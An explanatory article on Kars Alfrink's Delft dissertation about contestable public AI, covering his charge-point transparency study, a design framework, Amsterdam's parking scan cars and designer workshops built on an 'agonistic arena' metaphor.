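# Kars Alfrink's PhD dissertation on contestable artificial intelligence

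## Why does Alfrink want public AI to be open to dispute?

Contestable artificial intelligence is AI whose design and decisions people can dispute, and whose operators have to respond when they do. Kars Alfrink, a Dutch interaction designer, defended his doctoral thesis on the subject, *Contestable Artificial Intelligence*, at Delft University of Technology on 23 May 2024. His supervisors were Gerd Kortuem, a computer scientist in the university's design faculty, and Neelke Doorn, a philosopher of technology, with the design researcher Ianus Keller as co-supervisor. The Dutch Research Council funded the work.

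Alfrink defines public AI as adaptive data analysis that supports or automates decisions in the public sector. He includes systems that follow fixed rules as well as those that learn from data. He defines contestability as openness and responsiveness to dispute, and he wants it throughout a system's life, from early design to the individual decision. His research question is which "sociotechnical" changes would increase contestability, meaning changes to the technology together with the people, rules and organisations around it.

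The body of the thesis consists of four peer-reviewed papers that Alfrink wrote with his supervisors and others. For the first, the team showed drivers an electric-car charge point that displayed the reasons for its charging speed. The drivers complained that they could change nothing, which led Alfrink to shift his focus from transparency towards contestability. Earlier writing on contestability consisted mostly of principles, so for the second paper the team reviewed it and developed a practical design framework. They then applied the framework in a film about a parking-enforcement camera car. For *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), they interviewed 17 civil servants about the obstacles a city would face in putting contestability into practice. Designers who used the framework tended to return to mere transparency, so for the last paper Alfrink and Keller held workshops where 18 practitioners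 reworked a fraud-risk system using the metaphor of AI as an arena for conflict.

### From autonomy to contestability

Alfrink's argument starts from autonomy, which he defines as a person's effective capacity for self-governance. The definition comes from Carina Prunkl's *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (2023), which divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that people's values and beliefs are their own and not the product of manipulation or distortion. Agency means that people can act on those values and have meaningful options to choose from. Prunkl drew the distinction because policy documents invoked autonomy in support of different goals, some for protection against manipulation and others for human decision-making power. Preventing voter manipulation, for example, does not give a passenger authority over a driverless car.

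Most of Alfrink's later proposals serve agency. A right of appeal helps a driver who was fined by mistake, but it is much less useful to someone who hasn't noticed that a recommendation system shaped their preferences and so has no complaint to make.

Alfrink judges whether a system respects autonomy using a test from the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham. A system passes if the people subject to it could reasonably endorse it, either because it fits their own goals or because they can accept it as a fair term of social cooperation. This depends on how reliable the system is, whether people can fairly be held responsible for the inputs it uses, how much is at stake, and how the burdens fall across different groups.

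Smart charging shows how the test works. Local electricity grids cannot supply every car at full speed at busy hours, so operators vary the speed. Amsterdam's system, Flexpower, charges cars faster when solar energy is available and slower around peak demand. Drivers might object that grid capacity and sunshine are not their concern and should not make them wait. But the system is reliable, and the stakes are fairly low, since most drivers treat kerbside charging as a secondary source. The software currently models capacity for the whole city. If it adjusted speeds by neighbourhood, the burdens would fall unevenly.

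Smart charging does reasonably well on the test. Camera cars do worse, because they can misread number plates and the fines grow if the driver does not pay on time. Alfrink's field evidence on transparency, though, comes from smart charging, where by his own reckoning people had rather little to object to.

To respect people's autonomy, operators owe them enough information to carry out their plans and make sense of their situation, as well as some means of control. Ethical guidelines usually group these means under "human control of technology", which covers explanation, notice that a system is deciding, appeal, human review and sometimes the right to opt out. Alfrink calls the quality of a system that makes such control possible "contestability". He took the word from Hirsch and colleagues, who had studied software that scored psychotherapy sessions and found that the counsellors wanted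 to be able to challenge its reports.

A second reason concerns error. Hirsch and colleagues expected models to keep making mistakes, some of them serious. David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology, had argued that people decide about new technologies without knowing their effects, and should therefore keep watching for errors and keep their decisions reversible. On this view, disputes also help the operator by showing where a system is going wrong. Alfrink adds a political ideal, agonistic pluralism, which treats conflict between legitimate opponents as permanent and potentially productive.

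Adding a human reviewer is not necessarily enough. Alfrink draws on Sarra's legal argument that contesting a decision means engaging with its substance, in an exchange between the person affected and the person in control. That exchange requires both an explanation of how the system reached the decision and a justification of why the decision is a good one. For example, a parking authority can explain a courier's fine by showing the photograph and the payment record, but it must also justify fining someone who stopped for four minutes to unload.

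### The limits of transparency

Alfrink's review of the research gives several reasons to doubt that transparency, the more familiar remedy, is enough on its own. Some opacity comes from corporate secrecy and some from the public's lack of technical knowledge. The hardest kind to overcome comes from the models themselves, which can represent the world in ways that people do not. Full disclosure can also expose personal data, give away trade secrets and help people game the system. Even placebo explanations can raise trust, while too much information can lower it. In an experiment Alfrink cites, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people were worse at spotting a model's mistakes when explanations accompanied its output, probably because they had too much to take in.

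Some authors conclude that contestability can replace transparency. Walmsley argues that people need not know exactly how a system made a decision to challenge it. This view is attractive where nobody can fully explain the model, but it is hard to reconcile with Sarra's demand for an exchange of arguments, since people cannot argue against a decision they know nothing about. Alfrink concludes that contestability requires transparency but that transparency alone is not enough. His main evidence that it is not enough is the charge-point study.

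### The charge-point study

Alfrink's introduction uses the name Transparent Charging Station for two different objects. The original was a speculative design by the agency The Incredible Machine for the grid operator Alliander and the charging institute ElaadNL, whose *Transparent Charging Station* page dates it to 2017. It was a provocation for museums and fairs. According to CLICKNL's *Transparant Charging Station* (2019), visitors received charge cards that gave them roles with different priorities, such as diplomat or criminal, and the installation displayed every user's personal data to increase the friction.

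The drivers in the study saw a prototype from a follow-up project, which ElaadNL and the agency began in 2019 with the city of Amsterdam and the Amsterdam Institute for Advanced Metropolitan Solutions. The project aimed to find out whether an explanatory screen could work on existing Flexpower stations. The prototype was a full-size cardboard replica of a street charge point with a tablet on top. The tablet listed the "rules" that set the charging speed, the current state of each rule and, once a session had started, its effect on the speed. One rule gave priority to shared cars, an idea also used in the speculative station. At the end, the screen showed a receipt with a code for a digital copy. The replica could not charge cars, and someone advanced the screens with a concealed remote control as the drivers swiped their cards and plugged in.

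Alfrink and his co-authors set up the replica beside working fast chargers in the centre of the Netherlands and recruited drivers on the spot, five on one day and four on another. The drivers thought aloud while they simulated charging, then answered questions. Between the two days, the designers fixed some usability problems, for example by replacing amperes with kilowatts.

For the experts' views, the team relied on project documents. *Data underlying the publication* (2022) lists ten of them, including a press release, proposals, a requirements document and slide decks. Alfrink also attended the design meetings, kept a field journal and advised on the design. People write funding proposals and press releases to persuade, so these documents are better evidence of the project's official case for transparency than of what its members thought privately.

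The team drew two themes from the documents. Project members held that truthful information produces transparency, and that transparency lets drivers assess whether the system treats them fairly. (The Dutch word *eerlijk* means both "truthful" and "fair", and in one passage it is unclear which the writer meant.) The members' motive was largely practical, because they feared that drivers would reject smart charging if its workings stayed hidden. The proposal likewise presented visibility as a way to encourage adoption.

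The interviews produced four themes: transparency affects what drivers are concerned about, burdens them, encourages strategic behaviour, and makes them want control. The team then compared the two sides and identified three tensions, over the quality of information, the level of concern and the sense of control.

The experts put their faith in truthful, detailed information, but drivers wanted to plug in and leave. "I just want to charge," one told the researchers. Most started the session the wrong way, by trial and error, even though the instructions were in front of them. Amperes meant little to them; one driver wanted to know how full the battery was and how long the rest would take. Several found the screen overloaded, and some were confused because they assumed they had to act on everything it showed.

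The automation itself did not alarm people much either. Most drivers were indifferent to it or welcomed it as a way to keep the grid stable and use power sustainably, and one thought that drivers should not get to choose when the collective interest conflicted with their own convenience. The policy of giving shared cars priority provoked them, and the software mattered because it carried out that policy. None of the nine drove a shared car, and many focused on this rule and ignored most of the others. Some accepted the environmental reason for it. Some wondered who decided what counted as a shared car, and what would happen to one from outside Amsterdam. A driver who lived in the city feared, half in jest, that its left-leaning politicians would go further and make private owners wait behind three shared cars. The same driver said that slower charging would feel like a punishment after racing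 around to find a free charger.

The third tension concerns what drivers could do with the information. The experts expected drivers to be able to act on the explanations. Some drivers talked of charging off-peak or when the sun was out, to save money or be greener, but when the researchers pressed them, they often admitted they would probably change nothing. Many mistook the rules for options and looked for ways to select a better price or a faster charge. One driver, on learning that there was nothing to select, asked, "If I have no influence on it, what should I do with it?"

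Alfrink and his co-authors concluded that designers should treat transparency as communication between experts and citizens, with channels for citizens to answer back, rather than as a product feature. *Designing a Smart Electric Vehicle Charge Point for Algorithmic Transparency* (2020), an earlier paper on the same study, suggested that transparency benefits professionals more than the citizens it is supposed to serve. *Contestable City Algorithms* (Alfrink, Turel and colleagues, 2020) used the charge point to argue that public decision-making systems need to be contestable.

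### Did the drivers want contestability?

The study supports the claim that explanations alone did little for these drivers. It gives much weaker support to the claim that what they were missing was contestability, because the team never tested a version of the charge point that offered any control. They acknowledge that control might have made the explanations more welcome, as it had in earlier research, but that opening up the system further might also have made overwhelmed drivers more anxious.

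The drivers may have wanted control partly because a list of rules on a touchscreen looks like a menu. They wanted settings, such as a cheaper session or the choice to be generous to a shared car. Alfrink means something more demanding by contestability, a dialogue with the people who run the system in which citizens can dispute the policy as well as the outcome. The complaints about shared cars come closest to this, and the transparent screen prompted them, which counts in transparency's favour.

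When the researchers asked drivers what they would do about a decision they disliked, most said they would look for another charger. Hardly anyone thought of trying to influence the people who had built the system, although one mentioned complaining on Twitter. Alfrink and his co-authors interpret this using the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" (leaving a service) and "voice" (speaking up to change it). They suggest that the drivers chose exit because they had no clear channel for voice, or because they felt no loyalty to the organisation behind the charger. That may be right, but drivers who can easily leave may simply have no wish to argue. These drivers could realistically go elsewhere because Flexpower ran on only 452 of Amsterdam's 2,503 charging stations in July 2021, about 18 per cent, whereas someone with a parking fine has no alternative. The case for contestability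 is strongest for people who cannot leave, and for them it rests far more on the argument from autonomy than on what these nine drivers said.

The sample limits the evidence further. The drivers were highly educated, and electric cars then belonged mostly to affluent or professional people. The team interviewed only people who drove electric cars, so it did not hear from others, such as residents losing a parking space to a charger. The team also met the drivers at a fast-charging site and asked them to imagine charging on a city street, where they would have been under a different kind of time pressure.

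The technology was also simpler than the word AI suggests. In a university profile, *Designing the sparks for a conversation*, Alfrink said that machine learning set the charging speed, but in his thesis he calls the software deterministic, meaning that it follows fixed rules. He maintains that the whole arrangement was still complex and unpredictable enough to raise questions of control. Even so, a list of rules can describe a rule-based charger quite accurately, and the study warns that the design it describes may not suit systems that work with probabilities.

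Alfrink objects that transparency relies on explanations that leave busy citizens to check whether a system is fair. The same objection applies to his own proposal, since contestability requires someone to notice an error and pursue it. In the thesis's conclusion, he replies that citizens should be able to expect public AI to meet adequate standards of safety and reliability without having to complain first, and that reporting a failure should take almost no effort.

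## What makes an AI system contestable, and what would a city have to change?

The charge-point study led Alfrink to contestability, but practical suggestions for achieving it were scattered across law, ethics and computer science. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) collected these suggestions and sorted them into a framework meant to guide designers while leaving them free to find their own solutions.

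The researchers searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for articles and conference papers from 2016 to 2021 whose title, abstract or keywords mentioned AI, design and contestability, or a related word such as "dispute" or "controversy". The search returned 1,600 records. They found another 1,128 by following citations to and from the useful papers, removed 21 duplicates and screened the remaining 2,707. They read 126 in full and kept the 19 that described changes someone could make to a system or to the organisation around it. They grouped these proposals into five features of a contestable system and six practices for developing one.

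### Five features and six practices

Developers create built-in safeguards, which limit what a system can do on its own. One proposal is to have a second automated system outside the organisation check every decision, and to send disagreements to a person. Human controllers, the officials who work with the system's output, use interactive controls to correct or override it. Decision subjects, the people the system decides about, can sometimes use these controls too, for instance to add missing facts.

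Explanations are mainly for decision subjects. They should make clear that a system has made a decision, how to contest it, and why the organisation considers it a good decision under its own rules and the law. To provide such explanations, the operator has to store the inputs, the state of the model and the rules in force at the time. Some researchers also propose a sandbox where people can change the inputs and see the effect on the outcome. This can work even when the operator will not disclose the rules.

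Decision subjects, or third parties acting for them, can use intervention requests to ask a person to review a decision. They can also examine the system as a whole using tools for scrutiny, which are mostly documents about how developers built the system, how well it performs and how its code relates to the policy it is supposed to carry out.

Some of the features have much more literature behind them than others. By the team's count, 14 of the 19 papers discuss human review and intervention requests and 13 discuss explanations, but only two support built-in safeguards.

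The six practices cover the whole life of a system, and most of them fall to its developers.

| Practice | Stage | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ex-ante safeguards | Making the case for a system | Assess likely harms; refuse to accept a system that people cannot contest |
| Agonistic development | Design and acquisition of data | Let the people affected argue about what the system measures and values |
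| Quality assurance during development | Building and testing | Test for bias; gather feedback while there is still time to act on it |
| Quality assurance after deployment | Deployment and monitoring | Watch for unfair outcomes; learn from corrections and appeals |
| Risk mitigation | All stages | Teach operators and decision subjects what the system can and cannot do |
| Third-party oversight | All stages | Let trusted outsiders audit the system, including its confidential parts |

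In keeping with agonistic pluralism, the framework requires people to agree only on how they will handle disagreements, so developers need not settle every dispute in advance. A careless developer could take that as permission to release a poor system and wait for complaints. Alfrink and colleagues recognise this danger and argue that dispute procedures must make those responsible account for the choices that led to the dispute, which requires a traceable record of those choices. This would make carelessness easier to prove, but only after someone had been harmed and complained. The framework's early-stage practices do more to prevent carelessness, provided somebody enforces them. The team found that certification schemes, one possible means of enforcement, are typically voluntary and run for profit, with little evidence that they increase trust.

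The framework was also untested when it appeared. Most of the 19 papers are theoretical, and the few about a specific setting cover healthcare, smart cities or online content moderation. The team did not explain how to use the framework in a design project. They expected it to suit local public services, but not autonomous weapons, where the stakes are extreme, or shared control of self-driving cars, where there is no time for a dispute. Three years later, *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a paper on explainability and contestability in public-sector AI, still described such principles as hard to put into practice.

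### Why a human reviewer is not enough

European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention only when a decision is fully automated. An organisation can therefore meet the requirement, or escape it, by putting a person at the end of the process. Almada, a legal scholar whose work is among the 19 sources, argues that this person may be a poor safeguard if they see only what the system shows them or have no authority to overrule it. Reviewers can also be biased and do worse than the machine, so Almada wants organisations to compare the two.

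Alfrink and colleagues hold that people subject to a decision must be able to put their case to someone who will answer it, and who can reverse the decision, make a new one or compensate them. A reviewer who rereads the file without discussing it with them does not make the decision contestable, even if the reviewer is well informed and has full authority. An automated reply does not qualify either, because a computer can report how it reached a result but cannot argue about whether the result was right.

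Appeals of this kind take effort from the person who has already suffered from the mistake. The team suggests ways to make them easier, such as letting people talk directly to the decision-maker, letting others represent them, and publishing past appeals so that people can compare their treatment and find others in the same position.

### Amsterdam's parking cars

Parking enforcement in Amsterdam already has a human reviewer. The city was one of 13 Dutch municipalities using camera cars, or scan cars, in January 2021. Officers drive the cars through paid-parking areas while software reads number plates and checks them against a national parking register. If nobody pays within five minutes of the scan, an inspector examines four photographs to check that the software read the plate correctly and that the driver had not just stopped at a traffic light or to unload. The inspector works for the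 company that operates the system, and can send a colleague on a scooter to check in person. If the inspector finds no special circumstances, the municipal tax authority looks up the car's owner and sends the fine.

Alfrink notes that the city added the review only after the cars were in use, when it became clear that some drivers had a good reason not to pay. The city also built a website where drivers can see the photographs and object within six weeks. In an opinion piece, *Contestable AI gives citizens more control over smart technology* (2023), he partly credited Amsterdam's vocal citizens for what the city had learned.

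The reviewers do not catch everything. According to Linda.nl, the broadcaster NOS asked four cities about objections to scan-car fines and found that Amsterdam upheld 66 per cent, Utrecht and Rotterdam 75 per cent, and The Hague 37 per cent. People with a good case are probably more likely to object, so these figures are a poor guide to fines in general. But when a city cancels two-thirds of disputed fines, its first check is missing many mistakes. Appjection, a service that helps people object, told NOS that the cars often fail to recognise when someone is unloading, which a warden on the spot would not have fined.

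More recent evidence supports this. The Dutch data protection authority examined the cars in *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026) and linked wrongful fines to the cars' limitations. A machine-written summary in an incident database, the OECD's *Dutch AI-Powered Parking Scanners Issue Hundreds of Thousands of Wrongful Fines* (2026), reports more than 500,000 wrongful fines a year across the Netherlands, over 10 per cent of the fines, and attributes them to the system's inability to judge the circumstances. Yet in the municipalities the authority studied, an employee checked the results before a fine went out, as Gemeente.nu reported in *(Onterechte) parkeerboetes door scanauto's zijn primair verantwoordelijkheid van gemeenten* (2026). This fits the observation in *Contestable Camera Cars* that Amsterdam has a person in the process more to comply with the law than to control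 quality.

### A film about rubbish

Alfrink and his co-authors based a film on their framework, in which a camera car looks for rubbish, not parking offences. They took the idea from an Amsterdam pilot and liked it because rubbish is banal but people still have a real stake in it.

The film, which lasts 1 minute and 57 seconds, shows a car photographing rubbish in the street. The system builds a heat map, and lorries go to the highest-priority places first. The film then presents three risks. People feel watched and spend less time in public spaces, which researchers call a chilling effect. The system mistakes other objects for rubbish, which leads to confrontations with the collectors. And the model, trained on old data, no longer matches conditions on the street, so rubbish piles up where no lorry comes.

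The citizens in the film dispute the system in four steps. They use explanations to understand it, contact the city through a channel that is part of the system, discuss their concern with a representative, and agree with the city on what to do. As a result, the city displays the car's purpose on its bodywork and discards personal data before transmitting the images. A person now checks the images before anyone acts on them, and developers regularly update the model with new data.

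This is a fairly easy test of contestability. Every dispute ends in an improvement that few people would oppose, but according to agonistic pluralism, some conflicts last.

Seven university colleagues, all academics in design, AI and ethics, graded a rough cut of the film in February 2022, and the team revised it in response. Between May and September, the team showed the finished film to the 17 civil servants, who all worked with AI for Amsterdam, in online interviews that usually lasted 30 to 45 minutes.

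Ten of the 17 interviewees worked in urban innovation and research, so they knew more about pilots than about systems in daily use. Only two came from the department for traffic, public space and parking. All of them gave first impressions, and none had the chance to argue with a colleague who disagreed. The team interviewed no citizens, companies or campaign groups. The interviews are therefore useful evidence of the obstacles inside a city government, but they cannot show whether citizens would want to contest systems the way the film depicts.

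### Who would complain?

The team sorted the answers into 13 challenges under three themes: enabling citizens to take part, embedding AI in democracy, and building the city's capacity to act responsibly.

On the first theme, one civil servant thought the film assumed "a very assertive citizen" and an official with the time and commitment to respond. People may not know that software played a part in a decision about them. Some residents wrongly believed that the parking cars recorded the likenesses of passers-by. City staff also misunderstood some of the technology. When one model scored 0.8 on a measure of how closely the area it marks in an image overlaps with the correct area, people inside the organisation described this as 80 per cent accuracy.

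The civil servants did not want a separate desk for complaints about algorithms, since citizens cannot be expected to know whether an algorithm caused their problem. They preferred to keep the city's single phone number and have staff pass questions to someone who understood the system. Some development teams were already answering citizens' emails, although several respondents thought this should not be the teams' job.

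Several civil servants raised a more fundamental objection, based on what they called reporting inequality. Residents of affluent neighbourhoods report stray rubbish more often than people in disadvantaged areas, and get better service than the city considers fair. One purpose of the rubbish-detection pilot was to correct this by having cars look for rubbish instead of waiting for reports. If the city then adjusted the system whenever people complained, the same affluent residents could regain their advantage by complaining more.

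Other respondents replied that a change prompted by a single complaint may still be right if it benefits most citizens. Many thought that officials and developers should interpret and weigh complaints before acting on them. To reach a wider range of people, the city sometimes pays citizens to take part in consultations or holds events at festivals and community centres. Alfrink also wants elected representatives to play a larger part, because direct participation often attracts the same people.

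These replies only partly resolve the problem. Officials can discount a flood of complaints from one wealthy district, but they cannot weigh complaints that nobody made. Letting them decide how much each complaint counts also hands discretion back to the organisation whose decisions are in dispute. Elected politicians might correct for this, but surveys that Alfrink cites show that political engagement in Amsterdam is also unequal across income and education. For rubbish, at least, the city can send the cars everywhere and compare what they find with what residents report. It has no such check on wrongful fines, which come to light mainly when someone objects.

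### Policy, contracts and slow organisations

The second theme is who decides on the use of AI to carry out policy. Civil servants saw this as a political choice that the municipal council should debate. But politicians often lack the knowledge to debate it properly, and the developers who have that knowledge are not accountable to voters. When a new city government changes a policy, nobody routinely updates the software that carries out the old one.

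Citizens who object to a decision can already complain, file a formal objection, go to the ombudsperson or appeal to a judge. A court can, in effect, examine the system as well as the decision, and one civil servant described showing a judge the images the parking car captured. But these procedures are slow and stressful, rely heavily on paper mail, and can make people feel like offenders. Alfrink found that citizens could usually talk to somebody when they first asked a question, and again if they reached a court, but had few chances to in between. Amsterdam was considering easier ways to resolve disputes, but mostly as an innovation topic rather than as part of daily work.

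The third theme is the city's capacity to make changes. One respondent called pilots "the easy part". Moving a successful pilot into daily use can take three to five years. The city's contracts with system suppliers typically run for three years, so if officials learn in the meantime that they should have demanded more transparency, they may have to wait for the next tender. Complaints also get lost between departments. A resident with a parking problem tends to contact the district office, which passes the complaint to parking enforcement, which may have to send out a street officer.

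Contestability would also require money for software, staff to answer complaints, and representative consultations. One civil servant said the likely result was a backlog like the one for freedom-of-information requests, where colleagues were two years behind. Alfrink accepts that talking to everyone in person will often be too expensive. He also suggests that the expense could limit the use of AI, since a city that cannot justify the cost of making a system properly contestable should reconsider whether to use AI there.

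### The five loops

From the interviews, Alfrink and his co-authors assembled a model of how disputes could change a public AI system. It starts from the ordinary democratic process. Citizens elect policy-makers, developers turn the resulting policy into software, and the software, together with officials, produces decisions that affect citizens. Disputes can enter this process through five loops:

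- L1: citizens appeal against individual decisions.
- L2: citizens take part in developing the system.
- L3: citizens take part in making the policy.
- L4: developers monitor appeals as a whole and correct the system.
- L5: policy-makers monitor appeals as a whole and correct the policy.

Suppose, in an example that is not from the study, that the city fines a courier while she is unloading parcels. The photographs show a parked van with its doors closed, so the inspector has no reason to object. She appeals, explains what she was doing, and an official cancels the fine (L1). If the city does nothing more, the next courier will get the same fine.

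Now suppose the staff who handle appeals keep count and notice hundreds of similar cases in shopping streets before noon. Developers could have the car pass a second time before anyone issues a fine, or tell inspectors to send a colleague to those streets (L4). But if the problem is too few loading bays, or rules that allow too little time for unloading, only policy-makers can fix it (L5). Couriers could also help test the revised system before launch (L2), or argue for more loading bays when the city next reviews its parking policy (L3).

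*Contestable Camera Cars* recommends all five loops, but Amsterdam's efforts, like most of the research, concentrate on individual appeals and on participation in development. Basic connections are missing. Inspectors could report faults through a system linked to the developers' software, but citizens could not. Most participation took place within individual projects and had no effect on the policy behind them. Alfrink concludes that contestable public AI requires changing how the executive uses technology to carry out policy, and that influence over models and data is not enough.

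The monitoring loops count only the people who appeal. If couriers appeal because their employers help them, but parents dropping off children at a nursery pay without appealing, the city will see the problem with deliveries and miss the one outside the nursery. Staff would also have to check a random sample of all fines, including undisputed ones.

National politicians have so far left the policy loop to the cities. In *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2026), a set of parliamentary questions, the Dutch MP Schilder asked whether an estimated half a million wrongful fines a year pointed to a structural problem in how municipalities use scan cars. Gemeente.nu reported that the minister, Heerma, declined to intervene, answering that wrongful fines are never desirable but that municipalities are responsible for their own parking policy and enforcement.

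## What did designers make of AI as an arena for conflict?

The framework and the five loops describe what a city could add to a system, but designers who worked from the framework tended to go back to focusing on transparency. For example, a designer can follow the advice to provide explanations and produce a clear page of data, but still give people no one to argue with. Alfrink concluded that designers need a guiding idea as well as a list of features, so that they know what the features are for.

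Alfrink took the idea of a generative metaphor, a comparison that produces new insights, from Donald Schön, who wrote about how professionals think. Schön held that defining problems in social policy is harder than solving them, and that people often define them by seeing one thing as another. For example, someone who sees a public AI system as a sealed box will look for ways to open it, while someone who sees it as an arena will ask who the opponents are and whether they can meet on fair terms.

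### Opponents who need not agree

The idea of AI as an arena for conflict comes from agonistic pluralism, which the political theorist Chantal Mouffe developed in opposition to deliberative democracy. Deliberative democrats, such as Jürgen Habermas, want citizens to reason together towards decisions that everyone could accept. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism?*, Mouffe argued that this kind of theory is too individualistic and rationalistic to help democracies deal with people's disaffection. In her view, a rational consensus that includes everyone is impossible, so a society that claims to have reached one is ignoring some people.

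Suppose a resident lets her flat to tourists to pay the mortgage, and the noise keeps her neighbour awake. A deliberative democrat would look for a rule that both could accept. Mouffe would expect whoever lost out to keep objecting, and would want the rule to stay open to challenge.

Electra's *agonistic democracy and populism*, a magazine essay, distinguishes enemies, whom people want to destroy, from adversaries, whose ideas they fight but whose right to defend those ideas they respect. Agonistic politics tries to turn enemies into adversaries, but it excludes people who reject the basis of pluralist democracy. It therefore needs some agreement, at least on the terms of the contest. Critics complain that Mouffe does not properly explain why bitter opponents would keep to those terms.

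*Envisioning Contestability Loops* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2024) turned the theory into a metaphor for designers, the Agonistic Arena. On this view, public AI goes wrong because the people involved have too few opportunities to confront each other. Designers should accept conflict, bring the opposing parties into dialogue, and open both the general rules of a system and its individual decisions to dispute. Because no settlement is final, they should also make decisions easy to revise or reverse.

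### Redesigning a housing algorithm

To convey the metaphor, the team worked with an information designer, Leon de Korte, on a large comic-style infographic. It shows a system making a decision about a citizen, together with the five loops and all the framework's features except built-in safeguards. A citizen who objects can argue with an official in an "arena for debate".

After a trial with 19 master's students, Alfrink ran five workshops at Dutch design agencies that had experience with the public sector and with AI or other data-driven technology. Eighteen designers took part, in groups of three to five. On average, they had 14 years of professional experience and rated their knowledge of design for the public sector at 3.7 out of 5 and of design for AI at 2.7. Alfrink introduced contestable AI, the Arena and the infographic, then asked the designers to make an Amsterdam system more contestable.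 They sketched for about 40 minutes, alone or together, and presented their ideas to the group. In total, they produced ten concept designs.

The system concerned illegal holiday lets. Amsterdam allowed residents to let their homes to at most four tourists at a time, for up to 30 nights a year, and fined rule-breakers €8,700 to €21,750. Citizens could report suspicious lets, and in 2020 the city announced a pilot of a model that would help staff choose which reports to investigate.

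The model combined each report with data about the residents, the building and related housing cases from the previous five years, and produced a score estimating how likely the let was to be illegal. It used random forest regression, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data. A second method, SHAP, calculated how much each piece of information had raised or lowered the score, by comparing predictions with and without it. A civil servant would look at the report, the score and the SHAP results, and decide whether to investigate. Officers would then visit the home, and a lawyer would decide whether anyone had broken the rules.

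Alfrink thinks residents could reasonably object to some of this. The data included their gender, date of birth and family composition, for which nobody can hold them responsible. A resident who did not know about the report or the score would be surprised by an inspection. The city planned to give the SHAP results to the civil servant.

The city never fully piloted the system because of the pandemic and a new law that required hosts to have a permit and a registration number. The law made it more practical to find illegal lets by searching rental websites. The designers therefore had no real disputes over the system to learn from. The team had also looked for a case that was "not highly polarizing", even though the metaphor it was testing is about conflict.

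### Arena, Black Box and Sovereign

The researchers coded the designers' spoken descriptions of their concepts and grouped the proposals into "mechanisms", or techniques that make a system more contestable. They found that only four of the nine mechanisms they discussed expressed the Arena metaphor. They attributed the other five to two competing metaphors. In the Black Box, AI is something opaque that needs opening up. In the Sovereign, it is a wise and benevolent ruler that can coordinate society better than people can.

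| Metaphor | Mechanism | Example | On the infographic? | Designs, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Interactive controls | Officials adjust a score; residents correct their data | Yes | 4 |
| Arena | Intervention requests | Residents object at an "open desk" staffed by an official | Yes | 7 |
| Arena | Differential treatment | Honest mistakes bring lighter penalties | No | 4 |
| Arena | Input data revisions | Officials screen reports before recording them | No | 5 |
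| Black Box | Explanations | Inspectors bring a report with the reasons for their visit | Yes | 6 |
| Black Box | Tools for scrutiny | A public dashboard shows measures of bias | Yes | 7 |
| Black Box | Notifications | Residents hear when someone reports them | No | 4 |
| Sovereign | Annual assessments | Every citizen receives a yearly risk score | No | 2 |
| Sovereign | Incentives for social behaviour | Hosts see how lets affect their neighbourhood | No | 3 |

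The counts include designs in which a mechanism came up only once or twice.

Several of the Arena proposals dealt with weaknesses specific to this case. One group imagined a host called Joke (a Dutch woman's name) who forgets her registration number. The system would alert her and explain how to correct the mistake, and an enforcement officer would step in only if she disagreed or did not respond. Other designers distrusted the reports, since people can use them against neighbours they have fallen out with. They suggested considering who had made a report and how many people had complained about the same home.

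The researchers classed explanations under the Black Box because most of the designs described the data and procedure behind a decision without justifying it. A resident could learn that the number of rooms had raised her score, but not why the city limits rentals to 30 nights. The public dashboards likewise gave figures on fraud and bias but little about the policy. Notifications told people what was happening to them, but it was unclear whether they could stop the process before the next stage began.

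The yearly risk score conflicts most clearly with the designers' brief, which was to make it easier to challenge a system that scored reported homes. In this design, everyone in Amsterdam starts with a clean record and the city assesses them every year, whether or not anybody has reported them. They receive the data the city holds on them and a provisional risk score. One participant defended the idea by arguing that many people do not know they are breaking the rules. Alfrink and colleagues call it autocratic, because nobody can escape the calculation, and paternalistic, because it presents the calculation as a favour to the citizen.

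The same yearly letter would also justify the city's policy, set out what each political party thinks of it, and explain how to challenge the rules. The researchers found that most of the explanations lacked such a justification. They acknowledge that the letter leaves room for politics at elections, but object that it removes politics from how officials carry out the policy. This is a fair criticism of the scoring, but the rest of the letter would be a useful addition to a contestable system.

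### Did the metaphor work?

Alfrink and colleagues conclude that the Arena is "suitably generative", because four of the nine mechanisms expressed it. The workshops give only weak support for this, because Alfrink had taught the participants the metaphor shortly before they started sketching, and no comparison group worked without it. Nobody knows what the same designers would have produced from the list of features alone, or from a plain request to make the system fairer.

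The infographic makes the result even harder to interpret, because it included both interactive controls and intervention requests. A designer could have copied them without thinking of AI as an arena. Explanations and tools for scrutiny, which the researchers count as evidence against the metaphor, were also on the infographic, so designers could have copied those too. The five mechanisms that the designers added themselves are better evidence of how they were thinking. Two of these fit the Arena, two fit the Sovereign and one fits the Black Box.

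The total of nine also omits three elements of the infographic that few designers used. Two designs touched on monitoring, two on citizen participation in policy-making and three on participation in development, mostly in passing. Since the researchers' description of the Arena includes continuous monitoring, they could have counted at least that element in its favour. Adding all three would raise the score to seven out of twelve, even though the designers did little with them. These are the parts of the infographic that deal with the system and policy behind individual cases. On this evidence, the metaphor did not draw much attention to them, although 40 minutes of sketching may have been too short.

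Some of the classifications are debatable. One design would weigh a host's past good behaviour and contribution to society against an offence before deciding on a penalty. The researchers place it in the Arena because they count this as differential treatment, but a system that keeps a record of everyone's good and bad deeds could just as well belong to the Sovereign. Another design would notify a resident of a complaint, let her dispute it or make amends, and let the complainant decide whether to drop it. The researchers assign notifications to the Black Box because they lack two-way dialogue, but this one would start a dialogue between two people in conflict.

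Designers also mixed the metaphors freely. The yearly assessment appeared in designs from two agencies, and one of these was the only design in which the researchers found citizen participation in development fully present. The researchers take such combinations as a sign that designers' political ideas can be inconsistent. The designers may equally have had no overall metaphor in mind and were collecting ideas that seemed useful.

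The researchers inferred the two rival metaphors, partly from their knowledge of public debate about AI, and call them their "best assumptions" about what the designers may have been thinking. None of the questions prepared for the group discussions were about metaphors, and the published analysis covers only the descriptions of the designs. The team sent participants a draft for comment. The researchers disclose that they advocate contestability and had worked with some of the participants before. Alfrink ran the workshops and did most of the coding.

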